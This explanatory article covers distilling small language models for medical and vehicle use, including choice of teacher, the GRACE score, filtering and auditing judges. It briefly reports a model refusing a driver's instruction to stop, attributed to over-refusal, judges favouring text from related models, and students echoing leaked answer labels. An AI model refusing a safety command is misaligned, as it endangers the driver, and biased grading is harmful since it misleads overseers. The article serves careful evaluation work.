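# Distilling language models for safety-critical uses, and auditing the pipeline and its judges

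## What a distillation pipeline does and why safety-critical users build one

Knowledge distillation trains a small AI model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. With language models, the usual aim is a specialised model that costs little to run and fits on hardware the user owns, such as a hospital server, a phone or the computer in a car. Many projects also use a third model, the judge, to score or label text in place of a human rater. The judge often helps select the teacher outputs used for training and later grades the student, so its errors can affect both the student and the evaluation of it.

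A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute these probabilities, so that the tokens in the training text become more probable. Developers first train the model on a very large, general body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. A student usually learns from its teacher during fine-tuning.

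### From prompts to deployment

*MedPsy* (Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical medical pipeline. Its two student models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, answer medical questions on a laptop or phone.

The pipeline starts with prompts, the questions or records the teacher will respond to. Vitabile and colleagues took some from public collections. For others, they had a separate medical model, Fleming-R1-32B, write four multiple-choice questions about each page in a set of health web pages. The prompts determine what the training set covers, so it won't mention overdoses in children if none of the prompts do.

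The teacher model, Baichuan-M3-235B, is a medical model with 235 billion parameters. It then wrote out its reasoning and a conclusion for each prompt, and the final dataset had about 10 million rows.

The next stage is the filter, which is any rule, answer check or judge that decides which teacher outputs enter the training set. A rule might drop answers above a certain length. An answer check compares a multiple-choice answer with the answer key. Free text, such as advice to a patient, has no answer key, so developers need people or a judge to assess it.

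The developers then fine-tune the student on the remaining outputs, using one of several training objectives. Vitabile and colleagues added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts exam questions itself and receives a reward for correct answers.

The next step is grading. For exam questions, a model extracts the option the student chose, and software compares it with the answer key. For open-ended medical conversations, judges apply criteria that physicians wrote.

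Deployment can still change the model. To fit the larger student on a phone, Vitabile and colleagues stored its parameters at lower precision, which shrank it from 8.3 to 2.6 gigabytes and lowered its average score by less than one point. The heaviest compression they tried lowered the smaller student's score by more than 12 points, so a score measured before compression may not apply to the model patients use.

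### Probabilities and plain text

Suppose a teacher has generated "Take one tablet" in a patient's instructions and assigns a probability of 0.55 to "daily" and 0.40 to "twice" for the next word. The finished text will probably read "daily", and it would look the same if the probability had been 0.99. A student trained on the probabilities learns that the choice was close, which it could not learn from that text alone.

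Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) showed in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* how much a small model can learn from a large one's probabilities. An image classifier might give a picture of a BMW a very small chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot. The ratio between those chances contains information about which things resemble each other. On a standard set of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors and a small one with ordinary training made 146. When they also trained the small network to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training data. After one correction to how readily it answered "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

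Text alone discards most of this. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) trained machine translation students on the translation that a search through the teacher's options ranked highest. For German to English, that translation held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. Even so, their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. Collecting more text also recovers more of the lost information, because samples from the teacher give an unbiased estimate of its probabilities, as Lu (2025) points out in *On-Policy Distillation*. With enough answers to the same prompt, "twice" would appear in about 40% of them, but a pipeline that collects one answer per prompt gets only one sample.

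The kind of training a developer can do depends on the teacher. A developer who downloads an open-weight model can read its probabilities directly, and researchers call training on them white-box distillation. Commercial models usually provide only text. Training on that text is called black-box or response-based distillation, and according to *SODA* (2026), the standard method is plain fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. Providers may also withhold some of the text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes the model's working notes on a task as protected and absent from the final answer.

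Distillation has moved from training on a model's probabilities towards training on its text. *KDFP* (2026) traces the technique to a 2006 method for compressing large classifiers. Hinton and colleagues named it "distillation" in 2015, and a year later Kim and Rush extended it to whole sentences. In *Alpaca* (2023), Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 52,000 examples written by a commercial OpenAI model, for less than $600 in all. OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models, and disputes over such training have grown since. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "widely used and legitimate", but accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation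 attacks* (2026) estimated from early evidence that these defenses had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%. In a joint advisory on Chinese companies' use of distillation, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), recommend that providers subtly alter their answers when they suspect such a campaign. This would be a serious problem for any developer suspected by mistake.

### What makes a use safety-critical

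A use is safety-critical when a wrong output can injure or kill someone. A patient sent home with written instructions, for example, may have nobody there to notice a doubled dose. The worst errors are also rare, which makes them hard to find. If a student model writes one dangerous instruction in every thousand, a test on 300 cases will contain none about three times in four.

Average scores add to the difficulty because they don't show which questions a student model fails. Two students may each get 98% of answers right, with one failing on awkward phrasing and the other on questions about insulin. Vitabile and colleagues warn that in medicine a strong average can hide weakness on rare or complex cases, and their last training stage used mostly questions that the student had failed on every attempt.

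In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) connected four commercial language models to an open-source system that turns a driver's speech into control commands, and gave each model 30 instructions. One model refused an instruction to stop. They attribute this to over-refusal, a side effect of how AI companies train general-purpose models to behave. A general test of the model's ability would be unlikely to reveal how it behaves in a car. The trial shows that such failures happen, but it was not designed to measure how often.

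### Why the model is small

Privacy is one reason to distill a model, because a hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet has to send patient data outside its own systems. The American and European privacy laws, HIPAA and GDPR, both allow an outside company to process health records under contract, so *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (Garg, Raza and colleagues, 2025) goes too far in saying that they require processing on the premises. Sending data out still means contracts, security reviews and additional points of attack, and a local model avoids much of that burden. The paper defines "small" as at most 7 billion parameters, roughly what a user can run without a high-end graphics processor.

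Response time matters most in vehicles. In the trial by Feakins and colleagues, some models that do well on other tasks were useless for steering because they took many seconds to respond. A small model can still be slow. The 4-billion-parameter student of Vitabile and colleagues took a median of 8.75 seconds per answer on a laptop. The model they built it from, which is the same size, took 34.6 seconds because it wrote almost four times as many tokens.

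A local model also keeps working when the network fails. *Talk to Me, Jarvis* (2026) presents a fully offline voice assistant for autonomous racecars. Its small fine-tuned model recognised spoken commands faster and more accurately than the online models in the comparison. The task was to sort commands into a fixed list, and small models are best suited to narrow tasks like this.

Small models also cost less to run because each answer takes less computation, and AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper versions for customers. Lu adds that small models are easier to update. Safety engineers have another reason to prefer a student model. Its developer can read the fine-tuning data and decide when the model changes, neither of which is possible with a commercial model on someone else's servers. This control is partial because the developer usually cannot inspect the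 teacher's own training.

Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026), in *Position*, argue that organisations with these needs should keep knowledge in databases and explicit rules rather than in a small distilled model, and use small models only to turn free text into structured queries. They prove that if the correct answer depends on facts outside the input, such as which drugs a hospital currently stocks, the error rate of any model that cannot look those facts up can never fall below a certain level. The proof applies equally to a large model without access to the hospital's list, and a developer can give a student model that access. It is therefore a good argument against training a student model to memorise facts that change, but a much weaker one against distillation itself.

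### One model in several roles

There are few strong models, and a developer who has already paid for access to one will be tempted to use it throughout the pipeline. The same model, or a closely related one from the same company, may then write the training text, filter it and grade the student model.

Suppose this model has the wrong maximum dose for a painkiller. As the teacher, it writes that dose into its advice. As the filter, it checks the advice against the same wrong figure and passes it. The student learns the dose, and the model then marks the student's answer correct. No step compares the dose with a source outside the model, so a high score shows only that the student resembles its teacher, as it was trained to. Judges can also favour students trained on text that the judge or a related model generated, a bias known as preference leakage.

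Even careful projects can use the same model or tests for more than one purpose. Vitabile and colleagues considered three models as teachers. One of them, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, was also one of their three judges, and they used the same tests to choose the teacher and to report the final results. Still, GPT-OSS-120B was not chosen as the teacher and did not score highest even by its own grading, and all three judges ranked the five models in the final comparison in the same order. The judges agreed less on scores. On one set of medical conversations, one judge gave the larger student 74 and another gave it 51. Agreement on the ranking is decent evidence about which model is better, but it doesn't show whether any of them is good enough for patients.

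*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) shows how persuasive circular evidence can be. The researchers fine-tuned open models on conversations with ChatGPT. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the student models' outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4, a judge from the same company as the teacher, showed the same trends. But on benchmarks with fixed answers, the students scored no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. The fine-tuning had reproduced ChatGPT's confident, orderly style but not its accuracy. The judge's relation to the teacher can't fully explain its ratings, since the human raters made the same mistake. Students trained on one narrow kind of question did improve greatly, which is encouraging for specialised models.

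A set of answers that did not come from the teacher exposed the problem. For a safety-critical student, a gold set serves this purpose. Its test items are labelled by people or another source independent of the teacher, and are never used for training.

### Ten thousand drafts of discharge advice

Suppose a hospital wants a student model to write advice for discharged patients. A teacher model writes 10,000 drafts, and 800 of them contain a dangerous error, such as a wrong dose or a missing warning. A judge reads all the drafts, passing 95% of the acceptable ones and rejecting 75% of the dangerous ones.

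| | Acceptable drafts | Dangerous drafts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 8,740 | 200 | 8,940 |
| Judge rejects | 460 | 600 | 1,060 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The judge classifies 9,340 drafts correctly, or 93.4%, which is only slightly better than the 92% it would get by passing every draft unread. Two separate rates are more informative. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable drafts that the judge passes, here 8,740 / 9,200 = 95%. Specificity is the share of unacceptable drafts that it rejects, here 600 / 800 = 75%.

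The filter cuts dangerous drafts from 8% of the original collection to about 2.2% of the student's training data. But the 200 that remain are the ones whose errors this judge missed. If the student learns to repeat those errors and the same judge grades it, the judge will probably miss them again.

Medical readers may misread these two terms, because screening usually assigns them the other way round. In screening, sensitivity is the share of sick people whom the test flags. If dangerous drafts are treated as the disease, this judge has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%. A clinician who saw "sensitivity 95%" in the judge's documentation could easily conclude that it catches 95% of dangerous drafts, when it misses a quarter of them.

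## Choosing the teacher model

Before the hospital can collect its 10,000 drafts, it has to choose a model to write them. A much smaller model has to be able to learn from these drafts, so the model that scores highest on medical questions may not be the best choice. That score measures only how well a model does the task itself.

A teacher's accuracy can be almost unrelated to its student's accuracy. *In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter student separately on each of 15 teachers' solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. The rank correlation between the teachers' accuracy and their students' accuracy was only 0.11, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The most accurate teacher had 70 billion parameters, but its student was 7.7 percentage points less accurate than the best student. At one fixed sampling setting, the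 teacher with the best student had 3 billion parameters.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring*, had 11 teachers explain faults in simulated data from a spacecraft hinge. Among the nine teachers with complete tests, the teacher's accuracy again did not predict the student's score (a correlation of -0.07). This evidence is weaker because cost limits left some teachers with as few as 111 usable explanations and one with 2,044, and the students' scores closely followed the number of explanations.

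### Why a strong model can be a poor teacher

A small student may be unable to reproduce what a much larger model writes, especially long chains of reasoning, a problem researchers call the capacity gap. In the spacecraft study, two teachers wrote explanations that averaged more than 1,200 characters, and 38% and 56% of their students' outputs had a format that software could not read. The other nine teachers averaged 725 characters or fewer, and at least 94% of their students' outputs were valid. Sun and colleagues noticed this pattern only afterwards, and it rests on two cases, but length is very easy to check.

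Very short answers can also be a problem. Google's Gemma-2 models did well on the mathematics problems of Panigrahi and colleagues, but their students did poorly. The Gemma-2 solutions averaged 138 to 167 tokens, against 212 to 332 for the other teachers. A large model can skip steps in a calculation that a small one probably needs to write out.

The student also trains on the teacher's mistakes. Hundreds of correct examples can outweigh an occasional slip, but if the teacher gives the same wrong dose every time, the student will learn it as the rule. Imitating the teacher more closely therefore doesn't always improve the student. According to *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026), the difference between student and teacher can keep shrinking while the student gets no better at the task.

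### How much the size gap matters

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, varied the teacher's size and amount of training separately. They trained 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters, and used each one's probabilities, mixed with ordinary text, to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student from scratch. Among the teachers with the most training, the one the same size as the student raised the student's average benchmark accuracy by 4.3% over ordinary training, compared with 3.5% for the 3.8-billion-parameter teacher and 2.8% for the 8-billion-parameter teacher. The differences are small and the benchmarks noisy, but the results don't support the rule that bigger teachers are better.

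That experiment concerned pretraining, the general training that comes before fine-tuning. Most hospitals would start from a finished small model, and the answer may be different in that case. *Ministral 3* (2026), a paper on a family of small models, reports that the smaller of two candidate teachers gave better results in pretraining, but that students benefited from the more capable one in later training.

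*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) identifies two problems with earlier evidence for a capacity gap in fine-tuning. Earlier researchers had compared trained students only with each other. When Kajitsuka and colleagues added the untrained student to one of these comparisons, on mathematics, they found that fine-tuning had made most of the students worse. The earlier researchers had also kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which discarded the stronger teacher's extra correct answers.

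They then ran a more realistic test on 15 reasoning tasks where teachers outscored untrained students by more than 30 points on average. Each teacher contributed all its correct answers. When they compared teachers with 14 and 72 billion parameters, fine-tuning reliably helped on 11 tasks. The results on eight of those were consistent with a capacity gap, in which the smallest students did better with the smaller teacher. When they compared teachers with short and long reasoning, only two of ten tasks fitted that pattern. Where the teachers' accuracy differed widely, the more accurate one produced students that were as good or better, largely because it supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct examples.

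Kajitsuka and colleagues conclude that the gap exists but does not consistently dominate. It appeared in eight of 11 tasks, which is hardly rare, but most results come from single training runs and about 100 test questions per task. When they repeated four tasks with three runs each, no gap pattern held up. It seems reasonable to follow their advice to prefer the stronger teacher if it is clearly more accurate, and to consider cost and answer length if the candidates are close.

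A developer can also change teachers during training. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes starting with a weaker teacher that suits the student and moving to stronger teachers as the student improves. In a safety-critical project, each additional teacher is another source of errors to check.

### GRACE: predicting a good teacher before training

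Training a student on every candidate's output takes a lot of compute. Panigrahi and colleagues developed a score called GRACE (Gradient Cross-validation Evaluation) that uses the student's gradients to rank teachers before any student is trained. The gradient for a piece of text is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the student's error on that text. A large gradient means that training on the text would move the student far from its current behaviour.

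The calculation has four steps:

1. The teacher answers a sample of prompts. Panigrahi and colleagues used 512 prompts with four answers each, about a sixtieth of the full training set.
2. For each answer, the developer computes the student's gradient, averaged over the tokens. A random projection compresses it to 512 numbers, and multiplying by the logarithm of the answer's length corrects for the smaller average gradients of long answers.
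3. The developer divides the prompts into ten parts and sets one part aside. The gradients from the other nine, each scaled to length 1, show which directions of change are common for this teacher and which are rare.
4. The developer measures the gradients in the part set aside, giving more weight to rare directions, then repeats this for each part and averages the results.

The formula is

$$\mathrm{GRACE} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\mathrm{Tr}\left(B_i^{-1}A_i\right)$$

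Here $C$ is the number of parts. The matrix $A_i$ is the average outer product of each gradient in part $i$ with itself, which measures how large the gradients are in each direction. $B_i$ is the same average for the scaled gradients from all the other parts, plus a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

Suppose there are only two directions, and $B_i$ has the value 0.9 for the common one and 0.1 for the rare one. A gradient with a squared size of 1 adds about 1.1 (1 / 0.9) to the score if it lies in the common direction and 10 (1 / 0.1) if it lies in the rare one. A lower score is better. It means that the teacher's answers require small changes to the student, and that these changes are similar from one answer to another.

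The table shows how well this worked on three sets of questions. "Points lost" is the difference in accuracy between the best student and the chosen teacher's student.

| Student and questions | Rank correlation of GRACE with student accuracy | Points lost, choosing by GRACE | Points lost, choosing the most accurate teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B student, grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.86 | 0.3 | 7.7 |
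| 3B student, competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.88 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| 1B student, multiple-choice science (ARC) | 0.56 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The first row is the most favourable. On MATH, averaging the squared size of the gradients worked about as well as GRACE. On the science questions, the teacher's accuracy was the better predictor overall, with a correlation of 0.82, although GRACE picked a slightly better teacher. Medical exam questions probably resemble the science questions more than the mathematics. The GSM8K result also depends on how the student produces its answers. The correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.70 when the student always chose its most probable next token, a setting that a developer might use to get repeatable output.

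GRACE needs the student's parameters but only text from the teacher, so it works with commercial models whose probabilities are not available. It doesn't need correct answers to compare against, and computing the gradients for one teacher took about ten minutes on a single high-end graphics processor.

The lack of an answer key is also its main weakness for safety-critical work, because the formula doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct. A teacher that gives the same wrong maximum dose in clear, uniform language could get an excellent score. Panigrahi and colleagues describe a related failure, in which a teacher that repeats itself gets a deceptively good score because repeated text is easy to predict.

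Some alternatives need less computation. *From Weeks to Hours* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has each teacher rephrase a sample of questions in at most 100 tokens, then picks the teacher whose wording is most predictable to the untrained student. The paper uses this method to choose a teacher for medical reasoning data, but its evidence that the method predicts student accuracy comes from mathematics. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) scores each teacher using 200 of its outputs. When this score was used to choose among six candidate teachers, the resulting students were nearly as good as those trained by the best teachers. Both methods measure how well a text suits the student, so they share GRACE's weakness.

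### What three teachers passed on to one small student

A single score can also hide differences in what students learn. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) trained the same 0.6-billion-parameter student on the outputs of three teachers. The student had to write a short summary of each news article and assign labels such as sentiment and urgency. Two of the teachers had 8 billion parameters each. One was a version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, and the other was Llama 3.1, which answers directly. The third teacher was a commercial service that used a 120-billion-parameter model and added synthetic training examples. The training data from the two smaller teachers contained only their final answers.

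Three judge models from Google, NVIDIA and Mistral graded the results on 93 new articles. Chaganti excluded models from the teachers' and student's families because judges tend to favour their own text and text from related models. To test the panel, Chaganti paired 30 summaries with the wrong articles, and the judges accepted none of them as faithful. This shows that the judges can reject a summary of the wrong article, but not that they would detect one invented detail in an otherwise accurate summary.

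| Source of the student's training | Summary checks passed | Summaries faithful to the article | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B | 75% | 73% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 57% | 78% | 58% |
| Commercial service, 120B | 71% | 66% | 66% |
| No training | 56% | 70% | 48% |
| No training, 2–3 examples in the prompt | 70% | 83% | 58% |

The reasoning teacher's students wrote better, and the commercial service's students labelled better, measured against the judges' majority vote. Llama's students wrote no better than the untrained model, but they were the most faithful of the trained students on the 22 shortest articles. There, 74% of their summaries were faithful, against 55% for DeepSeek's students and 36% for the commercial service's. This is only an indication because there were so few articles, and the difference between the Llama and DeepSeek students across all 93 articles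 was not statistically significant.

For a hospital, the faithfulness column matters most. Both 8-billion-parameter teachers were faithful on 96% of the articles, so testing only the teachers would not have shown that their students differed. DeepSeek's students seem to have learned to include specific details without learning to take them only from the source. A student trained to write discharge advice could likewise invent details when a patient's record is only two lines long. Testing only the teachers also would not have shown that the untrained model, given a few examples in its prompt, was more faithful than any trained student.

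### A selection procedure

The hospital should first test the candidates on a gold set from its own wards. Suppose clinicians prepare 600 cases, list the correct doses and necessary warnings for each, and then grade two teachers' drafts. Teacher A writes 576 acceptable drafts (96%) and teacher B writes 564 (94%), but 12 of A's errors are dangerous, compared with three of B's. At those rates, 10,000 drafts would contain about 200 dangerous errors from A and 50 from B. If the teachers were equally dangerous, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in thirty, so B is the better choice unless further testing contradicts this result. Even a teacher that made no dangerous errors in 600 cases could plausibly make one in every 200 drafts.

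The untrained student should be run on the same test, with a few examples in its prompt. If its score is already close to the teachers' scores, distillation may not be worth doing. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that fine-tuning did not reliably help on any of three tasks where the teachers led by 20 to 30 points.

The hospital can then collect a few hundred outputs from each teacher that made acceptably few dangerous errors. It should check the outputs' length and format and, if several teachers remain, rank the teachers with GRACE. It should then train small trial students on outputs from each of the best two or three teachers, using the same prompts and the same number of examples, so that differences in quality aren't mixed up with differences in quantity, as they were in the spacecraft study. A second trial can use all the examples each teacher can produce within the budget, since producing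 more usable answers is an advantage.

Each trial needs at least three runs with different random seeds. In Chaganti's study, label accuracy ranged from 47% to 65% among DeepSeek's students that differed only in their training seed. If the hospital already has many labelled cases, one trial student should learn from those labels alone. Sun and colleagues found that such a student scored 0.87 out of 1 on fault diagnosis, against 0.78 for the best distilled student, though the label-only student was trained on more labelled records.

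Clinicians should grade the trial students the same way they graded the teachers, counting dangerous errors separately and including many very short records. The hospital should set the highest acceptable rate of dangerous errors before it sees any results, and reject any teacher whose students exceed it, even if their average score is good. It should also keep part of the gold set out of the selection, because luck usually inflates the winning candidate's score a little on the cases used to choose it.

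## Generating, selecting and filtering the teacher's outputs

Once the hospital has chosen a teacher, it needs prompts, drafts and a way to decide which drafts the student will learn from. Each step removes some faults and misses others, and a few introduce new ones. Suppose, as in the opening example, that 800 of the 10,000 drafts are dangerous. Both candidates in the selection test did much better, but larger numbers make a filter's effects easier to follow.

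### Collecting and writing prompts

The hospital's own past records make the most realistic prompts, once staff have removed names and other identifying details. The records show how doctors there write and which patients they treat, but they will contain few examples of a condition that comes up only twice a year.

A model can write prompts to fill such gaps. *Towards Scalable Customization and Deployment of Multi-Agent Systems for Enterprise Applications* (Dashore, Kulkarni and colleagues at the bank Capital One, 2026) used a language model to play the customers of a car-sales chatbot. At each turn, the model received the conversation so far, a list of things customers might want, a starting topic, the cars in stock and an invented customer profile. A hospital could vary patients' age, kidney function and current medicines in the same way. This covers unusual combinations of the listed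 details, but not details missing from the list.

The source of the prompts can greatly affect how well the student performs. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on training data for mathematics, code and science. With the same teacher and the same number of examples, students trained on the best and worst sources of coding questions differed by 17 points in average score. Students trained on the two best sources averaged 41.3, compared with 36.4 for a mixture of 16. Question quality therefore mattered more than variety on these exam-style benchmarks. A hospital has less freedom to choose its prompts, because they have to cover every condition its patients go home with.

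Model-written questions can also be unclear or unanswerable. *DKL* (2026) used a judge to rate question-answer pairs from 1 to 10 and kept only those that scored 10. This removed about 71% of the pairs that people had identified as ill-formed, and shrank two datasets by 26% and 32%. Filtering this way can't reveal which questions are missing from a dataset.

### Sampling several drafts for each prompt

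A teacher picks its tokens partly at random, so it can write several different drafts for the same patient. These drafts provide more candidates for filtering and show the student more than one acceptable wording. Guha and colleagues used 16 answers per question in their final dataset, which let them enlarge it without finding new questions.

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained some students on the correct solutions from 128 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems, and others on those from four attempts at each of 16,000. The students' scores were almost the same, so a few hundred problems may be enough to teach a student how to work through a calculation. This doesn't extend to facts, because the safe dose of one drug doesn't follow from the safe dose of another.

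Comparing several drafts also provides a simple check. If four drafts give the same maximum dose and a fifth gives a different one, a pharmacist should review the case. This catches occasional errors but misses any that the teacher repeats in every draft.

### Checking the format and the answer

Software can reject drafts that stop mid-sentence, use the wrong language or lack a required heading, such as "When to call a doctor". These checks are reliable and take little compute, but they don't test meaning, so a draft that says "take 40 tablets a day" would pass.

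Filtering by length or difficulty needs more care. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a project on models that reason about images, tried removing very short examples and selecting questions by difficulty. Both filters lowered the student's scores, which the researchers attributed to less variety in the answers, so they kept all 583,000 examples.

The hospital's list of approved drugs and doses can serve as a partial answer key for discharge advice. Software can extract each drug and dose from a draft and compare them with the list and the patient's prescription. This check would catch a tenfold overdose but miss an absent warning or a false explanation of a correct dose.

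Training a student on solutions filtered only by their final answer can make it more accurate while adding factual errors to its reasoning. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) kept a teacher's solutions to medical exam questions only if the final answer was correct. Training on these solutions raised an 8-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 74.7% to 84.1%, measured on its most common answer in 64 attempts. But a judge that read the student's reasoning one step at a time found factual errors in 50.3% of the steps, up from 30.6% before training. Two clinical experts each labelled 450 steps without knowing which model wrote them, and both found that the error rate rose by about 13 percentage points.

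The judge flagged only 17.3% of the teacher's own steps, so a perfect filter on the teacher's text would probably not have solved the whole problem. The student seems to have learned the style better than the facts, as earlier models trained to imitate ChatGPT did.

Strict answer checks also discard material without a checkable answer. Guha and colleagues removed proof questions from an earlier dataset because their software could not verify the answers reliably, and the student's average score fell from 41.9 to 39.4. In discharge advice, the part that cannot be checked may be what the patient needs most, such as what to do if the pain returns at night.

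*Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration* (2025) first discards reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, then uses a judge to look for invented or misleading steps in the rest. Checking answers first saves money because the judge has less to read.

### When the teacher sees the answer

When the teacher gets a case wrong on every attempt, developers often show it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. That reasoning passes the answer check almost automatically, but it can be poor training material.

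In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model solve the same 935 mathematics problems with and without being shown the answer. They kept only correct solutions and trained a separate copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1% on competition problems, and the other scored 78.9%. On harder olympiad problems, the scores were 71.7% and 44.4%.

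When the teacher could see the answer, its solutions often stated it near the beginning and then argued for it. The student learned to do the same, which is of little use when the answer isn't supplied. Most of the harm came from telling the teacher to reason towards the answer. When the prompt still showed the answer but told the teacher to derive it first, the student scored 90.7%, and with two more neutral instructions it scored about 94%. Lee and colleagues found no loss on multiple-choice tests, where the student only has to select an option.

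Even a few training texts written by a teacher that had seen the answer may matter in medicine. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, these made up only 4.3% of the training texts, but retraining without them cut the rise in faulty steps from 16.0 to 11.8 percentage points on a sample of 500 questions.

*Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) shows a more obvious form of the problem. The study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on an 8-billion-parameter teacher's reasoning about 18,388 published cases. The teacher had access to each diagnosis while writing and was instructed not to use it openly until the end. Its reasoning included sentences such as "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy".

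The student's input did not include the diagnosis during testing, but the student had learned to use the phrase "ground truth". In 33.9% of 2,000 test cases, it wrote that the "ground truth" was a particular disease, and 89.1% of those statements named the wrong one. In about three-quarters of the wrong cases, it then gave the same disease as its final diagnosis.

The researchers used a text-matching rule to delete these phrases from the same texts, then trained a second student on the result. Only three of its 2,000 test answers contained such a phrase. The table compares the models, none of which saw the diagnosis during the test.

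| Model | Correct diagnoses, all cases | Diseases with fewest training cases (median 7) | Diseases with most training cases (median 59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 15.5% | 14.8% | 17.7% |
| Unfiltered student | 17.2% | 10.4% | 28.6% |
| Filtered student | 19.6% | 13.3% | 29.8% |

The filtered student's lead over the unfiltered one is statistically significant but small, and it comes from only one training run for each. Only the filtered student did significantly better than the teacher, and its advantage disappeared on the diseases with the fewest training cases. All three models did badly. A simple search for the training case with the most similar wording found the right disease 39.4% of the time.

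The rule also matches only one family of phrases, so it leaves in any reasoning that the teacher built backwards from the diagnosis, which is the problem Lee and colleagues measured. Deleting the phrases also made the student express uncertainty less than half as often as a student trained on the unfiltered outputs, and clinicians might mistake this for greater reliability.

### Scoring by a judge

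What a judge can catch in free text depends on what it receives and what the developer asks it to check.

In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) planted defects in about a fifth of a set of model-written questions and answers based on contracts, medical abstracts and Wikipedia. A judge compared each answer with its source passage in one check and rated general quality without the source in another. Only 23% to 32% of the samples rejected by either check failed both, so neither check could replace the other. On a separate set of 3,507 dialogue replies, the general quality check passed only 14% to 45% of the replies that were faithful to their source.

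Together, the checks caught 82% to 90% of the planted contradictions when the two larger of three models wrote the samples, but only 20% to 30% when the smallest did. They caught at most 42% of the defects in the instructions. A judge's catch rate therefore depends on the kind of error and the text around it, so a developer can't assume that a rate measured on one dataset will hold on another.

The hospital's judge should at least have the patient's record and the list of approved doses. In the opening example, it passes 95% of the acceptable drafts and rejects 75% of the dangerous ones, which cuts the dangerous share from 8% of all drafts to 2.2% of those that pass (200 of 8,940).

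This average can hide a much worse result for a rare condition. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 drafts concern such a condition, and 60 of those are dangerous. Among these 200, the judge still passes 95% of the acceptable drafts, but it rejects only 30% of the dangerous ones because its training included little about the condition.

| Drafts on the rare condition | Acceptable | Dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
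| Judge passes | 133 | 42 | 175 |
| Judge rejects | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Of the 175 drafts that remain, 42 (24%) are dangerous, compared with 30% before filtering, so the judge has made little difference. These drafts are 2% of the original collection but contain 21% of the dangerous drafts that reach the student. Across all other conditions, 1.8% of the drafts left after filtering are dangerous. The hospital would see the problem only if it measured the judge's errors separately for each group of conditions.

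A stricter filter might require several judges to agree. If three judges each missed 25% of dangerous drafts independently, fewer than 2% would get past all three, but the filter would also reject about 14% of the acceptable drafts. Real judges often make the same mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller. In an experiment with short sentence pairs, *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) reports that going from one judge to three cut the number of examples from 16,147 to 6,438, while accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.1%. These accuracy figures cover only the examples that remained, so part of the small gain may come from dropping difficult ones.

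A judge that reads one draft at a time cannot detect some faults. Its own biases can skew the whole selection, for example towards a certain style, and the student can pick up some of the teacher's traits from text that looks harmless.

### Resampling until a draft passes

Many pipelines generate drafts for each prompt until the judge passes one, so every prompt ends up in the training set. This keeps hard cases, but it is risky when the judge is imperfect.

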